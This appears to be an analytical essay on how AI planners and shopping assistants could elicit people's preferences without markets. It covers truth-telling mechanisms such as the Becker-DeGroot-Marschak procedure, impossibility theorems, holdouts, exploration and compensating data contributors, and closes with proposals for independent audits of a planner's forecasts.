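Ova goes too far in using this kind of reasoning to argue that free reports become worthless whenever allocations respond to them, because people don't always gain from misleading the planner. A customer who pays for her own groceries has no reason to pretend to like saffron, and a mother whose son is allergic to nuts wants the assistant to know. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that free reports can carry more information the closer the two sides' interests are. Such reports are therefore much more useful to a shopping assistant than to a planner that rations goods without charge.

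Honest people can still be wrong about themselves, and Ova mentions a persistent gap between what people say in surveys and what they buy.

### Why a real stake can make honesty pay

In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that gives people a reason to state what something is worth to them. It has three steps:

1. A person states the highest price she would pay for a jar of jam.
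2. The experimenter draws a price at random, from a range that doesn't depend on her answer.
3. If the drawn price is at or below her stated price, she must buy the jam at the drawn price. Otherwise she gets no jam and pays nothing.

Suppose the jam is worth $6 to her and every price from $0 to $10 is equally likely. If she says $8, exaggerating changes the outcome only when the price falls between $6 and $8. She then has to buy the jam for an average of $1 more than it is worth to her. This happens a fifth of the time, so exaggerating costs her 20 cents on average. If she says $4, she misses good deals between $4 and $6, which also costs her 20 cents on average.

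| Stated price | Average gain |
|---|---|
| $2 | $1.00 |
| $4 | $1.60 |
| $6 | $1.80 |
| $8 | $1.60 |
| $10 | $1.00 |

She does best to answer honestly because her answer affects whether she buys the jam but not the price, which is drawn at random. In an ordinary negotiation, admitting that the jam is worth $6 to her could raise the price.

The procedure is affordable. The planner sells a jar to this woman 60% of the time, for $3 on average. If each jar costs the planner $5, it loses an average of $1.20 per answer. Asking 10,000 people like her would cost $12,000 plus the work of running the survey.

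But the incentive is weak near the right answer. An error of $1 costs her only 5 cents, which may not be worth much thought. People also misunderstand the rules. Timothy Cason and Charles Plott tested the selling version in 2014 with a card that everyone knew was worth $2, and most participants named a different price. Like prices, the answers also depend on income. And if a shop next door sells the same jam for $5, nobody should state more than $5, however much they love it. The procedure therefore works best for goods that people can't buy elsewhere, and those are the goods for which a planner without markets would need it most.

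Tokens work as well as dollars if people want to save them for something else. If the tokens expire on Friday and there is nothing else to buy, everyone will state the maximum.

### What no procedure can guarantee

The jam procedure gets honest answers by giving up some efficiency. The woman values the jam at more than its $5 cost, yet she goes home without it 40% of the time. Two theorems that Ova cites show that a designer often has to give something up.

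Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that when two people exchange goods they own, and might have any of a wide range of ordinary preferences, no procedure can guarantee all of the following:

- The result is efficient, so nobody could gain without the other losing.
- Neither person ends up worse off than if she had kept her own goods.
- Honesty is each person's best choice whatever the other does.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result in 1983 for one buyer and one seller of a single item. The requirement on the procedure is weaker, since honesty only has to be each person's best choice on average when the other is honest too. The two people's values are private, independent and drawn from overlapping ranges. Either can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure guarantees a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller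 does.

Suppose a bicycle is worth between $0 and $100 to the buyer and to the seller, with every value equally likely for each. The best possible procedure completes a sale only if the buyer values the bicycle at least $25 more than the seller does. Sales then happen in 28% of cases, although 50% would be worthwhile. The lost sales are the least valuable ones, so the pair still gets 84% of the possible gains. An outsider could make every worthwhile sale happen by adding an average of about $17 per pair.

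Ova presents these theorems as obstacles for planners, but they apply equally to two people haggling in a market. Markets mostly avoid the problem by having many participants, since one buyer among thousands can hardly change the price by pretending to be uninterested. A planner that collected bids from thousands of people would benefit in the same way. It could also pay the subsidy from taxes or make participation compulsory, though compulsion would leave some people worse off. The theorems rule out perfect elicitation, but they don't show that planners can't learn what people want.

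### Whether a costly report is a price

Ova would reply that the jam procedure isn't an alternative to prices, because attaching a cost to a report reinvents the price. This is plainly right for the jam, since the woman states a price and may have to pay one.

Effort and fines work less like prices. Typing a complaint takes a minute whether the customer wants different onions or a different kitchen, so the effort shows that she cares a little but not how much. A fine for false claims costs honest people nothing. If inspectors visit one village in ten and fine liars heavily enough, both villages may report that they need 80 litres without giving up anything in exchange for the milk. This works only for facts an inspector can check, such as the number of children, not for tastes.

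Some procedures get honest answers without checking people's claims or making them give anything up. Suppose a planner has 50 vacant flats and 50 households. Each household ranks the flats, and the planner goes through the households in random order, giving each its favourite of the flats left. No household can gain by lying. But the rankings don't show how strongly anyone feels. A wheelchair user who needs the ground-floor flat and someone who slightly prefers it submit the same first choice. To tell them apart, the planner could check for the wheelchair or make people give up something for a better place in the queue.

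So the claim is false for reports in general but roughly true for what planners most need to learn from consumers, which is how much of one thing people would give up for another. People's choices reveal this only if they face the trade-off, and the rate at which they trade is effectively a price.

This argument shows that a planner needs something like prices for wants, but not that it needs private factories or a full market. For consumer goods, token prices in a planned economy's shops would meet that need, and so would regular experiments with real stakes. Ova's definitions separate prices from ownership, and the paper's main theorem doesn't cover market socialism or cooperatives because both keep prices.

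### Leaving some choices to people

The most direct remedy is a holdout, a share of decisions that the planner leaves to people so that it can keep observing their choices. If it leaves them 5%, it will observe 95% fewer human purchases, and the standard error of its estimates will be about 4.5 times as large. Each observation would have to carry 20 times as much information to make up for this.

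Asking people in the holdout to state their values, using the jam procedure to encourage honest answers, would help less than one might expect. The table assumes that values follow a bell curve, that the planner already knows its spread, and that the planner wants to find the average.

| Share of people who buy at the current price | Ordinary yes-or-no choices that equal one stated value |
|---|---|
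| 50% | 1.6 |
| 2.3% | 7.6 |
| 0.6% | 20 |

Buying a popular good already reveals most of the information in a stated value, so asking a 5% holdout for stated values would recover only about 8% of the old flow of information. The same holdout could make up the whole loss for a good that one person in 160 buys. Ye and Benton's writing experiment also worked with about a twentieth of the usual samples, but experts' standards for a good story probably change more slowly than families' tastes in food.

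A large planner may not need as many human signals as it used to get to estimate demand for popular goods. If it serves ten million households, a 5% holdout still contains 500,000, which is plenty for estimating national demand for milk. Estimates of local and unusual demand would suffer most. In a town of 2,000 households where 2% want gluten-free bread, a holdout of 100 households has a 13% chance of including none that want it.

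The planner also has to decide who chooses. Volunteers would probably enjoy shopping more than other people and could differ from them in much the same way as the remaining hand shoppers in the oat milk example. It would be better to pick one item in twenty at random from every household's list and let the household choose that item itself. The household would need to keep any money it saved, or it would have no reason to pick the cheaper cheese. Even then, some people would ask another AI to choose.

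### A small market inside a plan

A deeper problem with a holdout for producers is that its prices mostly reflect how much the planner decides to release. Suppose the planner runs most factories but leaves some steel to independent workshops, which trade it freely. If the workshops have q units of steel, another unit is worth 12 − q hours' wages to them. The price is then 9 hours' wages if the planner releases 3 units, and 2 if it releases 10.

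The planner could compare this price with its own shadow price. If it calculates that steel is worth 5 hours in its factories while the workshops pay 9, it should send the workshops more steel until they have 7 units and their price falls to 5. This puts the steel to better use if the planner's figure is right. But if the figure rests on a bad forecast and steel is really worth 8 in the planned factories, the workshops' price will still settle at 5, because the planner adjusts their supply until the two prices match.

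The independent sector could expose the error only if it had more freedom. A workshop might show that the planner's costs were wrong if it could sell pumps to the planned factories' customers, import steel or open its own mine. Shoppers in a holdout are similarly limited if they can choose only among goods the planner stocks.

### Deliberate exploration

Designers of recommendation systems have faced a milder version of this problem for years. A system that always shows the article it predicts will do best collects no data on the others. The simplest solution is to sometimes show a random article, which loses a few clicks at first but improves later recommendations. Better methods explore mainly where the system's estimates are uncertain. In 2010 Lihong Li and co-authors tested one such method on records from Yahoo's front page, where some visitors had been shown random articles. It used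 information about readers and articles, and got 12.5% more clicks than a standard method that ignored this information. Its advantage grew when data were scarce.

An AI planner could borrow these methods, but exploration would burden its users more. A bad headline wastes a second of a reader's time, whereas a family that receives fennel instead of celery has to cook it or throw it away. Readers also decide whether to click, so each random article tests the system's guess. An assistant that sends fennel and charges for it gets no feedback until somebody eats it, returns it or complains. Random variation can therefore supplement people's choices but can't replace them.

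Many of these methods also explore less as their estimates become more certain. That is sensible when the right answer stays the same, but people's tastes change over time, so a planner would have to keep exploring, and accept the losses this causes, even among goods for which its estimates seemed reliable.

### Who gets paid for contributing

In May 2024, while it was losing new questions, Stack Overflow announced a deal that gave OpenAI continuing access to its content through a paid service. It also has a partnership with Google. The programmers who wrote the answers got no share of the proceeds. Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, found that votes against the OpenAI announcement outnumbered votes for it by 1,065. One user complained, "We are literally curating Google's data set for free." The study covered people who chose to comment, many of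 them angry, so its figures don't measure what all users thought. But some people deleted their old answers or replaced them with gibberish in protest, which shows that a licensing deal can damage the supply it depends on.

Paying contributors is fairer but hard to do well. A fixed fee per answer would attract people who paste in AI-written text, as paid surveys already do. The planner could instead pay for how much a contribution improves its estimates, but then most people would earn almost nothing. If the planner has records from 10,000 similar households, one more record reduces its typical error by about 0.005%. Together the 10,000 records are valuable, since without them the planner would have no information about such families, but each record is easy to replace, so the households would get a better deal by bargaining as a group.

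People will also trade data for a service. Liu and colleagues describe how the research collection WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to share their conversations. The logs are public, and several of the studies of user feedback rely on them. But Liu and colleagues had to use conversations with older models because few logs from newer ones were available.

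AI companies can still get this information from their own users. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, an early version of their Stack Overflow study, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) warned that OpenAI could extend its lead by learning from its private conversations with users while public sources shrank.

Companies could share some of what they learn without publishing conversations. For example, a company could publish weekly counts of how many people had trouble with each software library. To protect privacy, it would have to leave out topics that only a few people had raised, so the counts would miss the first reports of new problems.

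### Who can check the new signals

A shop's price is visible to its rivals, and anyone who thinks it is too high can try to undercut it. Corrections, expert judgments and holdout results usually sit on one company's servers, and the company has good reasons to keep them there. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI and Google moved away from Scale AI after Meta invested in it, because the data Scale held could expose their research priorities. In March 2026 hackers stole an estimated four terabytes of data from Mercor. Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that the stolen files included experts' passport scans and records of how Anthropic labels safety data. Foody told Lazarus that every leading lab had since expanded its work with Mercor, but 茄子's article, published two weeks later, cites a report that Meta had suspended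 its work with the company and not resumed it.

Secrecy matters more when the company that runs the planner also decides whether people still need to choose for themselves. A grocery service that wanted to end its holdout could report that its forecasts matched people's choices almost perfectly, and no outsider could tell whether this was true. An independent body could require the service to submit its forecasts in advance. The body would have to draw the sample of households itself, at random, because the service knows which households are easiest to predict. It could then publish the forecast errors for each kind of good.
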